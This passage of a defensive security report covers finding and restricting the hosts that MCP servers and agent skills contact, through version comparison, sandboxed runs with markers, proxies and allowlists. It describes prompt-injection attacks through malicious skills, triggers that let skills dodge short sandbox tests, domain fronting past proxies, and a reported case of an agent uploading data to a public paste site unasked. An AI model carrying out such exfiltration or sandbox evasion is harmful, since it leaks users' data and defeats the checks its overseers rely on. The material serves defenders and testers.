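Copies are common enough for this to matter. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) describes MCPZoo, a collection of 113,927 MCP servers, of which 64,611 are unique and the remaining 43% are duplicates. Zha's team removed only 702 duplicates from 10,823 entries, so the share of duplicates depends on where researchers look and what they count as a copy.

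Peng's team had the same problem with Android apps, because one developer might publish hundreds of wallpaper or travel apps that differed only in their pictures or city. They merged apps by the same developer that requested the same permissions, which reduced 157,856 apps to 71,331. They kept similar apps by different developers separate, because many developers had used the same app-building software for different purposes.

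Merging by account name would not stop an attacker with many fake accounts, as in the MIOU operation, so the reviewer also has to compare the code and merge near-identical tools from different accounts. Copies of legitimate tools need merging too, because if 20 developers start from one template that contains a telemetry address, their 20 references to it reflect one person's decision.

The reviewer should merge copies when counting tools but still score each copy separately. Discarding near-copies before looking for outliers might have removed postmark-mcp, because its code was almost the same as Postmark's own. The best peer for a copy is the original, and any domain that appears only in the copy needs an explanation.

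### Comparing versions

A tool's earlier versions are often more similar to it than any other tool is. The reviewer extracts the domains from two releases and keeps those that appear only in the newer one. If version 1.3.0 of the weather tool contacts three domains and version 1.4.0 contacts the same three plus `example.net`, only `example.net` needs attention. This comparison excludes the publisher's own domain, which is as rare as `example.net` among similar tools, because version 1.3.0 already contacted it.

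The comparison should cover more than the list of domains. The reviewer should also look for:

- a domain that moves from the documentation into a network call
- an existing recipient that starts receiving a new kind of data
- a changed email address, webhook identifier or account name at a shared service
- a new dependency, or a new version of one, that brings its own hosts

Comparing a tool with its own earlier versions suits tools that become harmful after clean releases, as postmark-mcp did. The Android studies don't show how well this would work, because they compared apps with one another. The false-alarm rate would depend on how often honest publishers add domains, which probably varies between a small weather tool and a large server with monthly releases.

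Comparing a tool with its peers can help explain a change. If 15 of the 40 other weather tools add the same domain in the same month, its score is only 1.39 bits, and a shared supplier has probably moved or a shared library has been updated. But an attacker who took over that library would produce the same pattern. The reviewer should score a new domain against the group before the change, when *n* was still 0, and then find out which library introduced it.

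This requires dated copies of the whole group, because the contents of such a collection can change quickly. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier release of the MCPZoo collection, which had 90,146 servers in December 2025. The July 2026 release had about 24,000 more, although some of the increase may come from more thorough collection.

Comparing versions cannot catch a tool that is malicious from its first release, like the fake crypto-exchange servers, or a lapsed domain that passes to a new owner. If a remote server's code is private, the reviewer can compare only its tool list and any externally visible behaviour over time. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 640 remote servers across four rounds of measurement in July 2026, so repeated checks are practical.

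### False alarms when harmful tools are rare

The rarity of malicious tools limits the precision of peer comparison too. Suppose 1 tool in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious tools while wrongly flagging 2% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 tools:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tools | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless tools | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| All tools | 100,000 | 2,093 |

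Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are correct, a precision of about 4.5%. The rate of 1 malicious AI tool in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has reliably measured the actual rate. For half its alerts to be correct at this rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless tools.

Someone has to check the alerts. The CHABADA reviewer needed about two minutes for a benign app and up to five for a suspicious one. At that rate, 2,093 alerts would take about 75 hours. Tracing the owner of an unfamiliar domain would probably take longer than reviewing an app.

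A second check can improve precision considerably if it uses different evidence. Suppose a review of ownership and version history keeps 80% of the malicious tools and 4% of the harmless ones. That leaves 76 malicious and 80 harmless tools, a precision of 49%. The calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. A small new company is likely to have a rare domain, a recent registration and a hidden owner, so its harmless tool could fail both checks.

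Under the same assumption, the Android programs would perform poorly as automatic filters, with a precision of about 0.35% for CHABADA and about 0.46% for MUDFLOW. Yet 26% of the apps at the top of CHABADA's rankings were malicious. These figures are not directly comparable because the true rate of malware in that store is unknown, but they suggest using peer comparison to choose a short list for people to review instead of blocking every tool above a threshold.

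#### What scanners report about MCP servers

Existing scanners for MCP servers already produce more alerts than reviewers can use. Chen and colleagues built MCPZoo partly to test these scanners. AI agents worked out how to install and run servers from public repositories, repairing them when they failed, and more than 37,288 ran well enough for dynamic analysis. Existing scanners classified 96.89% of the servers in the collection as risky.

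Fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were correct, and the scanners disagreed with one another. Under the rarity formula, a label that applies to 97% of servers carries only about 0.05 bits of information, so it is almost useless for deciding which server to examine first.

Zha's team measured precision by running five scanners on the same 100 servers and testing each alert in a sandbox:

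| Scanner | Confirmed alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 124 of 150 | 83% |
| The same language model on its own | 64 of 126 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 70 of 191 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | 19% |
| Cisco mcp-scanner | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The researchers built SCAN-MCP themselves. These alerts concern exploitable flaws, which are far more common than deliberate malice, so a search for malicious tools would not have the same precision.

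The scanners also found different flaws. Of the confirmed flaws in single tools, both SCAN-MCP and AI-Infra-Guard found 27, SCAN-MCP alone found 78, and AI-Infra-Guard alone found 43. Without its filters, SCAN-MCP produced 519 alerts, of which 168 were correct. The filters raised precision by removing 369 alerts, but 44 of those were correct.

Asking a language model to check its own alerts may remove few of them. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and a second agent using the same model kept just over 15,000. An agent using a different model kept only 438 (19%) of a random sample of 2,287.

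A lack of alerts doesn't mean a server is safe either. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack, and scanned them with mcp-scan. The scanner detected four, all of which had malicious instructions in their tool descriptions.

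## Observing a tool's connections at run time

Running a tool shows which hosts it actually contacts, including any whose addresses it gets only after it starts, while reading its code shows which hosts it could contact. For the invented weather tool, one call to `forecast` makes it contact all four hosts, including the one whose address appears only in the crash-reporting client's package.

However, the tool may contact further hosts for other inputs, for other users or on another date.

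### Running a tool in isolation

The reviewer runs the tool in a disposable container or virtual machine that holds no real data. Unique made-up values, called markers, stand in for the data the tool might take.

1. Create a fresh environment with invented files, settings and credentials, and put a different marker in each.
2. Start recording, then install and start the tool.
3. Call each of the tool's functions with valid arguments that contain further markers.
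4. List the hosts it contacted and search the outgoing requests for markers.
5. Repeat the task without the tool, and set aside any connections that appear in both runs.

Putting a different marker in each data source shows where leaked data came from. A weather tool normally sends the city in a tool call to a forecast service, but a marker from a fake SSH key, the kind of file that gives access to other computers, should never leave the machine.

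Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, used this method to check the findings of a static scanner. If the scanner reported that a skill might send an SSH key to an outside endpoint, they placed a marked key where the skill would look for it. An agent then used the skill for an ordinary task, such as working on a private code repository. If the marker appeared in an outgoing request, fixed rules classed the finding as confirmed. These tests and manual review together confirmed that 627 of 2,473 candidate skills were malicious.

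Recording has to start before installation because some malicious packages, such as mcp-server-pg, send data out while they install.

The reviewer also has to decide what to do with outgoing connections. Blocking them is safest, but it can hide hosts that the tool would contact later. The weather tool contacts `maps.example.org` first. If the sandbox refuses that connection, Python raises an error and the function stops before it reaches the other three hosts. A stand-in server that answers every request would let it continue, although some tools need a particular reply.

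The fifth step matters because agents also contact hosts on their own initiative. *AgentSpy* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data but uploaded it to a public paste site to get a URL it could cite. If that had happened during a test, a reviewer might have blamed the tool for the upload.

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent on each task four times, with and without the skill, first in an ordinary environment and then in one that also contains a decoy, such as an unrelated credential. It discards any effect that also occurs without the skill.

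### What each kind of record reveals

A program usually first looks up a host's IP address in the domain name system (DNS). It then connects to that address and, for most web traffic, sets up encryption with a protocol called TLS. The program's first TLS message normally gives the hostname in plain text so that a machine serving several sites can present the right certificate. The request itself is encrypted.

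| Record | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DNS log | The hostnames a program looks up and the addresses it receives | Connections to fixed IP addresses, encrypted lookups, and whether a connection followed |
| TLS server name | The hostname given for an encrypted connection | The path and contents of the request, and sometimes the real hostname |
| Intercepting proxy | The full URL, headers and body | Traffic that bypasses the proxy or rejects its certificate |
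| Operating-system monitoring | The process that connected, the address and port, and the files it opened | The hostname and the encrypted contents |

Encryption can hide hostnames as well as contents. A program can send its DNS lookups over an encrypted web connection, so an ordinary DNS log shows at most the name of the lookup service. A newer TLS feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the real server name and shows only a general one belonging to the company that handles the connection.

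An intercepting proxy can read encrypted requests if the reviewer installs the proxy's certificate authority on the test machine. The proxy poses as each host, decrypts the request, records it and passes it on over a new encrypted connection. This doesn't work if the program accepts only one particular certificate. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a commercial sandbox, SandyClaw, that decrypts traffic this way and also logs DNS lookups.

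Of the four records, only the proxy's would show which of the weather tool's hosts received the city. It would also have shown the hidden blind-copy address in postmark-mcp's requests, even though those requests went to the expected mail provider.

Operating-system monitoring can reveal a leak without decrypting anything. In an example from *AgentSpy*, an agent runs a skill's script, and the agent's log shows one successful command. The system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, show that the script opened a private SSH key and then connected to `drop.example.net`.

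Combining these records works best. For example, neither a DNS log nor operating-system monitoring would show the hostname behind the fake crypto-exchange servers' fallback connections to Cloudflare. But a proxy that captured all traffic could probably have read the requests, because the code did not check certificates.

### SandScope

In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran popular MCP servers with a scanner called SandScope. It plants markers in environment variables, files and tool arguments, then checks whether they appear in the text a server returns to the model. It can also recognise markers encoded in simple ways, such as base64, but not encrypted or compressed ones.

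SandScope records signs of network use separately, but does not capture all traffic. These signs include output that mentions an outgoing request and, when a network monitor is active, the host and port of any connection the monitor blocks.

SandScope can run some programs in a WebAssembly sandbox, where they can access only selected settings and one folder. Most real MCP servers can't run there without changes, so it starts them normally and relies on a separate sandbox, such as Docker, to contain them.

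#### The controlled test

The researchers first tested SandScope on 30 small programs in Go, Python, Rust and TypeScript. It flagged 16 of the 18 programs that had something to detect and none of the 12 harmless ones, for a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.889. Because only 12 programs were harmless, the perfect precision is weak evidence of how rarely SandScope would raise false alarms on real servers.

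Both programs that SandScope missed were beacons, which are built to contact an outside host, as malware does to get instructions from its operator. Their output contained no trace of this, so SandScope had nothing to match. A record of their connections would not have depended on what they printed.

#### One hundred repositories

For the main study, Tan and colleagues chose 100 popular MCP-related repositories on GitHub.

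| Stage | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Selected | 100 |
| Resolved for scanning | 91 |
| Completed a first, shallow scan | 35 |
| Completed a deeper pass | 33 |

Of the 56 that failed the first scan, 31 did not start properly, 19 could not be built, and six failed or timed out during a call. Dedicated MCP servers passed much more often (28 of 42) than repositories that only included some MCP code (7 of 49). The median scan took 3.2 seconds, so the main difficulty was getting the servers to run. Repairing failed servers can help, as AI agents did for the MCPZoo collection.

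In the deeper pass, SandScope called tools whose descriptions suggested that they read or reported information, and avoided those that seemed to write, delete, install or run things. It filled text fields with markers, file path fields with the location of a marked file, and number fields with small constants.

Markers reached the returned text in 12 of the 33 repositories, but this is not a count of vulnerabilities. One server returned a marker from its environment variables, where a real key could have been. Another only repeated an invalid repository name in an error message.

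#### Declared and observed network use

Tan and colleagues also compared the network use declared in the 33 repositories with what they recorded in the deeper pass. They counted a repository as declaring network use if at least one tool's name, description or input schema suggested that the tool might communicate with outside services.

| | Outbound activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
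| **Network use declared** | 5 | 14 |
| **Network use not declared** | 4 | 10 |

The 14 "declared only" repositories are not false alarms, because a declaration covers everything a tool can do, and a few test calls may not trigger all of it. A server for a cloud database, for example, may not contact its provider until the user supplies an account. SandScope also skipped, by design, many tools that might have used the network.

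The test detected network use in only five of the 19 repositories that declared it. Because it missed the other 14, a run with no observed connections is weak evidence that a tool stays offline.

The four "observed only" repositories are more relevant to a reviewer looking for unexpected endpoints. In one, SandScope called a desktop configuration tool whose metadata did not indicate network use, and the monitor recorded refused connections to an outside host that provides browser support.

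The connections may have a harmless explanation, such as a browser component that downloads files when it starts. The monitor blocked them, so the record can't show what the tool would have sent. The reviewer would next find out which library made the request and who owns the host. In other cases, the scanner may have caused the mismatch by missing or misreading the tool's description.

### AgentSpy's rules for untrusted domains

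*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent and every program it starts, using a small virtual machine for each task. Its four classes of rules cover reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting untrusted domains.

For the last class, each task has an allowlist of hosts. A connection to any other host raises an alert that identifies the process responsible. The model's provider is on the list because the agent cannot work without it, and a tester can add a package registry for a task that needs one. AgentSpy lets the attack continue inside the virtual machine, so later steps can raise alerts too.

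The researchers tested these rules on five attacks from Skill-Inject, a collection of tasks in which a skill tells the agent to run a malicious script. The attacks were data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. The agent did each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in total.

The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that included the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks and raised no alerts in the other 32 runs, which gives a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.78. These figures cover all four classes of rules, so they do not measure the accuracy of the domain rule alone.

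All four misses involved the backdoor. Its script added an attacker's server to the settings of Git, a program developers use to store and share code. The agent sent no code there during the test, so AgentSpy had no connection to record. The domain rule would raise an alert if the agent later sent code to that server while AgentSpy was running. Comparing the settings files before and after the run would have exposed the address sooner.

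An allowlist for each task works well when the tester knows which hosts the task needs, but it is harder to write for an agent that searches the web. In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues examined 88 task-model combinations in which every run had passed its tests. In eight of them, the agent had contacted a service irrelevant to the task. Such an allowlist would flag these connections even if no skill or tool had caused them.

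AgentSpy's monitoring had no statistically significant effect on how long the agent took. With ten runs for each condition, however, the test could detect only large delays.

### Logging requests from real MCP servers

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents GrantBox, a sandbox built around ten real MCP servers with 122 tools. The servers manage cloud infrastructure, email, Notion workspaces, local files and other services. A proxy gives the local servers web addresses, so GrantBox can start, monitor and restart them all in the same way.

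A separate interceptor records the HTTP requests that the servers send to outside services, including the API calls, the authorisation steps and the values passed. A tester can then follow data one hop further than with a log of tool calls. For example, if an agent calls a tool to update a Notion page, the interceptor can record what the server then sends to Notion.

To study prompt injection with GrantBox, the researchers generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious instructions, 36% of which aimed to steal data. They then tested four older models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3, on the requests with malicious instructions inserted.

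| How the agent worked | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Chose each step after seeing the last result | 90.55% |
| Made a complete plan first | 79.05% |
| Both | 84.80% |

These figures measure how often the agents followed malicious instructions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many outgoing requests the interceptor captured or how well a reviewer could find unexpected endpoints in its log.

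### How much runtime evidence improves detection

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured the benefit of running skills before judging them. They tested the same language model on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills with different evidence:

| Evidence given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| The skill's content | 0.70 |
| Content and sandbox records | 0.85 |
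| Content, sandbox records and static findings | 0.89 |

With all the evidence, the system found 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with a language model also found 68 malicious skills, but it wrongly flagged 40 harmless ones. The two systems differ in design, so runtime evidence may not account for the whole difference.

In the sandbox, an agent ran the safe parts of each skill, skipped anything that might steal data or run an unknown program, and noted what it had skipped. These notes help identify malicious instructions, but they cannot reveal a second host that the tool would have contacted after a skipped step.

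Runtime observation also works for tools written in any programming language. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. A static analyser missed all seven written in JavaScript, while a sandbox flagged all nine. The collection contained no safe servers, so the test could not measure false alarms.

### What a test run leaves out

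Zhao and colleagues classify findings as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive so that missing evidence is not mistaken for evidence of safety. A finding is confirmed if the harmful effect occurs. It is refuted only if the tool reaches the suspicious code under full monitoring and the effect does not occur. It is inconclusive if the tool never reaches that code, the agent refuses to cooperate or the monitoring is incomplete. A reviewer listing endpoints could likewise record, beside the hosts, which functions ran and which network calls in the code were never reached.

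#### Tools that need credentials

Many tools do nothing useful without an account. A fake API key can show which host receives the key, but the service will reject it, and the tool may stop before it contacts any other host. Several of GrantBox's servers had the same problem. Its Alibaba Cloud server, for example, needs real cloud infrastructure, so a full test requires someone to set up the services and fill them with data.

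A tool will usually run further with a test account that has invented data and few privileges than with a fake key. Simulated replies take less work, but they can make the tool behave differently than it would with the real service.

#### Inputs, dates and other triggers

Some malicious tools act only under particular conditions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called Stealth Ops that downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, is on a machine whose name suggests a live business system, and is running outside working hours. A daytime test in an ordinary container would probably miss the download.

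The researchers ran 4,287 suspicious skills in containers with fake credentials and recorded network traffic and system calls. They tried three to five inputs for each skill, with a limit of 60 seconds. Of these skills, 762 behaved suspiciously, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious.

Two reviewers then examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that the tests had not confirmed as malicious. They judged that 93.2% contained malicious behaviour that had not been triggered in the 60 seconds. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session, such as storing a payload in one and running it in the next. The 93.2% figure is better evidence of how much a short test leaves unexplored than of how many skills are malicious, because nobody had observed the code's harmful effects. Applied to all 4,130 skills, it would imply about 3,850 dormant malicious skills, roughly 25 times the number confirmed.

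Testers can change the clock, the machine's name and the user's privileges, and run the tool for longer. They cannot try every combination, so SkillSentry uses the skill's code to choose which conditions to test. If a skill checks for a certain file before acting, SkillSentry creates that file. If the test still does not reach the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry marks the result "unresolved".

On one benchmark, SkillSentry detected 96% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. A language model simulates its test environment, and SkillSentry records tool calls and their effects instead of network packets. It can show that a skill tries to send a decoy to an outside service, but identifying the hosts that the skill's libraries contact would require a separate test.

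#### Remote servers

If someone else runs the MCP server, the reviewer can record only the traffic between the client and that server. *Exposed by Design* ran full tests on 414 remote servers over the internet, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received public advisories. Tests like these can show how a server responds to hostile input, but not which companies receive the data it forwards.

A marker, such as an email or web address that has never appeared anywhere else, can sometimes provide indirect evidence. If the reviewer gives the marker to the server and someone later writes to the address or visits the page, that shows someone has used the data. It would not necessarily identify every organisation that received the data, and most recipients would never send a message or open the page.

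## Restricting destinations and handling an alert

After checking a tool's hosts, a reviewer can decide which ones it may contact and have a separate program refuse the rest. For version 1.4.0 of the invented weather tool, the rules might be:

| Host | Finding | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `api.example.co.uk` | The publisher's own forecast service | Allow |
| `maps.example.org` | A map service that most similar tools use | Allow |
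| `in.crashlog.example` | A familiar crash-reporting service that also receives the city | Allow for now, and ask the publisher why it needs the city |
| `stats.example.net` | Unknown owner, new in this version | Refuse and investigate |

Blocking `stats.example.net` would also stop the forecast, because the tool connects there first and fails when the connection is refused. A reviewer should therefore test a rule before applying it to everyone's machines.

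### How an outbound allowlist works

An allowlist is only useful if the tool cannot go around it. Syed recommends enforcing network limits in the operating system or container, independently of any checks in the server's own code. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, a connection goes through these steps:

1. The operating system starts the command without direct network access. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network environment with no outside connection. On macOS, the system blocks connections other than the one to a proxy.
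2. Claude Code sets standard variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which direct the command's requests to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the requested hostname with lists of allowed and denied domains.
4. If the hostname passes, the proxy looks up its IP address. It refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the cloud credential address.
5. The proxy opens the connection or refuses it. Claude Code names a refused host in the command's result.

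A program that ignores the proxy variables has no other route to external hosts. If an allowed site redirects the program to another host, the program has to request a new connection through the proxy, which checks that host too.

The message in the command's result is enough to explain a failure, but an investigation needs a lasting record. A company can replace the built-in proxy with its own to log the traffic. Claude Code's domain lists then no longer apply to that traffic, so the company's proxy has to enforce the rules itself. Each log entry should give the time, the tool and its version, the host, the port and whether the proxy allowed the connection. The log should also include permitted connections, in case a host later proves harmful.

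Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, the list of allowed domains is empty, and Claude Code normally asks about each new host. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns that people who see many such prompts start to approve them without reading. The `strictAllowlist` setting avoids this by refusing unlisted hosts without asking.

### Rules for a machine, a tool or a task

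| Scope | Example | Main weakness | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | An administrator's list for Claude Code | Every tool can reach hosts that only one of them needs | Work that needs a host the administrator has not added |
| Tool | A list for one local server in VS Code | All the tool's functions share the same hosts | Installation at launch, updates, and tools that open any web page |
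| Task | Hosts approved for one Claude Code command | Someone has to judge each new list | Tasks that turn out to need another host |

Rules for each tool suit most MCP servers, because a server usually needs only a few hosts. VS Code supports such rules for local servers on macOS and Linux. According to its *MCP configuration reference*, each server can have its own `allowedDomains` list, while a shared list can only deny domains. The sample configuration starts a server with `npx`, which downloads the package if it is not already on the machine, but its list of allowed domains does not include a package registry. If the sandbox also covers the download, the first launch would probably fail.

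VS Code also approves a sandboxed server's tool calls automatically, so users don't get to read the arguments before the server receives them. This is reasonable for a weather tool but not for an email tool, which can send a private message to the wrong person through an allowed host.

In auto mode, where a classifier model reviews actions instead of the user, Claude Code can set network rules for a single command. Claude lists the hosts that the command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. Approval opens those hosts only while that command runs. However, because the model writes the list, a prompt injection could lead it to request an attacker's host, and protection would then depend on the classifier.

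#### Checking what the sandbox covers

A sandbox may not cover every tool. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, which would include a skill's script. It does not cover local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access, or Claude Code's own tool for fetching web pages.

Docker Sandboxes, which run coding agents in isolation, have a similar gap. According to Docker's *MCP gateway*, the agent reaches all its MCP servers through one gateway. But local servers run on the user's machine, outside the sandbox, and can use that machine's network. To restrict a local server's connections, the administrator has to put the server inside a boundary, for example by running Claude Code and everything it starts in one container.

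With a remote server, rules on the user's machine can only permit or refuse the first hop. A company can still choose which remote servers and tools its staff use. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes lists of permitted and forbidden servers. Since the July 2026 revision of the protocol, a network gateway can also permit one tool on a server and refuse another, because the tool's name is in a request header (Model Context Protocol (2026)).

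#### When ordinary work fails

Most database drivers and the remote-login program `ssh` ignore the proxy variables, so they fail in Claude Code's sandbox even when the host they connect to is on the list. Docker commands do not work there either.

Claude Code offers two ways around such failures, and both weaken the allowlist. A user can exclude a command from the sandbox, which gives it full network access. Claude can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. If the user has already approved all commands that start with `curl`, a common download program, a failed `curl` command can be retried outside the sandbox without a prompt.

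An administrator who needs a firm boundary can turn off these retries and stop Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable. Some work will then fail until the administrator adds a host or finds another way to run it.

### What MCP Apps declare

MCP Apps is an optional extension that lets a server supply an interactive interface, such as a weather dashboard, that the host application displays. The July 2026 specification gives such extensions a formal framework. VS Code still labels its MCP Apps support experimental.

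The interface is a web page inside an iframe, a frame that isolates it from the rest of the application. The server declares the domains that the page needs in four lists, described in Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp*:

| List | What it controls | If the list is empty |
|---|---|---|
| `connectDomains` | Network requests by the page's code | No connections |
| `resourceDomains` | Images, scripts, styles, fonts and media | No outside resources |
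| `frameDomains` | Other pages inside the interface | No such pages |
| `baseUriDomains` | The base address for relative links | Only the page's own origin |

The host application turns these lists into a content security policy, a set of browser rules that limit which addresses a page may use. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) requires the host to block undeclared domains. The host may set tighter limits than the server requests, but not looser ones. The proposal also recommends that the host log each policy and warn users when an interface needs outside domains.

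In their example, a weather dashboard declares `api.openweathermap.org` for requests and `cdn.jsdelivr.net` for scripts and other resources. Both domains need review. A resource domain can also receive information, because a page can put data in the address of an image it loads. jsDelivr distributes files from public npm packages, so allowing it lets the dashboard load code from a very large number of authors.

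The server can declare its domains when it lists the interface and again when it delivers the page. If the declarations differ, the host application uses the second. A reviewer who reads only the first could approve a narrower policy than the one the host applies.

These declarations do not limit the server's own connections. The browser enforces the policy only on the page, and the server is a separate program, often on another company's machine. The page can ask the host application to call the server's tools, and the server can send whatever it receives to a destination that appears in none of the lists. For example, the malicious version of postmark-mcp could have declared four empty lists for its interface and still blind-copied every message.

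The policy is more useful against an attack on the interface itself. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) describes an attacker who uses an MCP tool to store a malicious script that runs when another user opens the interface. The policy would limit where that script could send data directly. A host application that asks the user before the page calls a tool would close another route.

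### Keeping rules up to date

#### Pinning versions

A rule applies to the version that the reviewer examined. Version pinning keeps that version in use by naming it in the launch command, for example `weather-mcp@1.3.0` instead of `weather-mcp@latest`. VS Code and Docker both use `@playwright/mcp@latest` in their examples, which is convenient but lets the code change without a review.

Specifying an exact version of a package does not necessarily fix the versions of its dependencies. That requires a lockfile, which lists their exact versions. For container images, Docker also lets users specify a digest, which is a hash of the image's contents. The digest still identifies the same image if the publisher moves a label such as `latest` to a new one.

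Pinning also delays security fixes. A developer who pinned the MCP Python SDK at version 1.29.1 would have kept the flaw that exposed login details. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP tool with its version, patch history and known problems. With this inventory, a company can find the affected installations and review the new release promptly.

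Users cannot pin a remote server to a fixed version. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without their approval. A host application can save the server's tool list and compare it with later ones, which is easier now that the July 2026 specification puts the list in a fixed order. The comparison would reveal a changed description or a new argument, but not a change in where the server forwards data.

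#### Reviewing new domains

A domain added by an update stays blocked until the reviewer knows who owns it, what data it receives and why the tool needs it. The reviewer should also revoke permission for domains that the new version no longer uses, since a later version could otherwise contact them unnoticed.

Some changes affect the configuration instead of the code. Docker's gateway ties a stored API key to the server's URL, so it can detect a changed URL before it sends the key. This protects against an edited configuration but not a lapsed domain, because the URL stays the same.

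#### Checks by registries

Registries are well placed to catch lapsed domains because they hold the addresses of thousands of servers. The official MCP registry checks control of a domain only at login, but a registry could run further checks on a schedule:

- Look up each server's hostname, and suspend the listing if its domain registration has expired.
- Ask the publisher to prove control of the domain again, and investigate if the proof has disappeared.
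- Compare the domain's creation date with the date of the listing. A later creation date suggests that the domain lapsed and someone registered it again.

A sale usually leaves the creation date unchanged, so the third check would miss it. Suspending a listing also does not protect people who have already installed the server, so host applications would need to run similar checks or receive the registry's warnings.

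### Services with many customers

An allowlist's main limit is that one host can serve many customers. A tool that is allowed to contact a file-storage service may be able to upload the user's files to the user's account or to an attacker's. The hostname that reaches the proxy is the same in both cases. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a broad domain that can be used to steal data.

Data can reach the wrong people without leaving the user's own account. The NSA describes GitHub tools that had access to all of a user's repositories, private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private content into a public repository using only requests to GitHub, which the user expects.

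Domain fronting can also bypass Claude Code's proxy, which normally relies on the hostname that the program supplies and does not read the encrypted request. The program names an allowed site when it opens the connection, then asks for a different site inside the encrypted request. This can work if one content delivery network serves both sites.

To tell these cases apart, the proxy or host application has to check more than the host:

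| Check | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account | An upload that uses an attacker's API key | A transfer to a public area of the user's own account |
| Path and method | A write to a repository outside an approved list | Harmful content sent to an approved path |
| Recipient | An email, chat message or webhook to an unapproved address | A recipient who forwards the data |
| Content | A message that contains a known key or a passport number | Encrypted data, or private text with no recognisable pattern |

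The NSA recommends that the outgoing proxy permit specific URLs and access methods, so a rule could let a tool read from a service without writing to it. A recipient check would have stopped postmark-mcp's blind copies if it had covered the blind-copy field as well as the visible recipients.

Claude Code can hide credentials from the commands it runs. A command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key only in requests to hosts the user has approved, so stealing the placeholder is useless. A malicious program could still use an attacker's key to upload files to an approved service. To prevent this, the proxy would also have to reject unfamiliar accounts.

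Most of these checks require the proxy to decrypt traffic, which makes some programs fail. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a user reports that a tool for searching Amazon's documentation failed with a certificate error behind such a proxy. A decrypting proxy also handles passwords and private messages, so the company has to protect both the proxy and its logs.

The extra work is easier to justify for some tools than for others. A forecast service that accepts only a city gives an attacker little room to send other data, so a rule that checks only the host may be enough. Email, file storage and code hosting need checks on accounts and recipients, because their normal use includes sending data to other people.

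### Working through one alert

Suppose the weather tool updates itself to version 1.4.0 on a machine whose allowlist covers only the three hosts that version 1.3.0 used. The proxy refuses a connection to `stats.example.net` and raises an alert. Most such alerts have harmless causes, but the reviewer keeps the host blocked and saves a copy of the installed package before doing anything else.

The reviewer searches the package for the host and finds it as the default value of `STATS_URL`. The user's settings do not define that variable, so the address came from the publisher.

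The registration record doesn't show the owner's name, so the reviewer has to ask the publisher who the owner is. The reviewer writes to an address from an earlier release, because an attacker who had taken over the project could have changed the current contact details.

**Identifying the data.** The request contains the city. One city reveals little, but a record of every forecast request could show where someone lives and travels. The host would also receive the network address the request came from.

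**Compare versions.** The host is new in version 1.4.0, but the release notes do not mention it.

**Test in isolation.** The reviewer runs the tool with invented data and a stand-in server that accepts the request. The request to `stats.example.net` contains the marker for the city, but no request contains the markers placed in a fake SSH key or a settings file. This result supports the reviewer's reading of the code, although the tool could behave differently under other conditions.

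The reviewer can then choose between three outcomes:

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| The publisher explains the host, other evidence confirms the owner, and the data suits the purpose | Allow the host for this version, and record the reason |
| The owner or purpose remains unclear, but the tool sends only limited data | Restrict the tool by blocking the host or returning to an earlier version |
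| The tool sends credentials or private files, or hides the destination | Remove the tool and replace the credentials it could read |

Here the publisher has not replied, so the reviewer restricts the tool. Blocking the host in version 1.4.0 would leave users without forecasts, so the reviewer pins version 1.3.0 and keeps `stats.example.net` off the allowlist. If the publisher later documents an analytics service and shows that it controls the domain, the reviewer can reconsider.

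#### Removing a tool and replacing credentials

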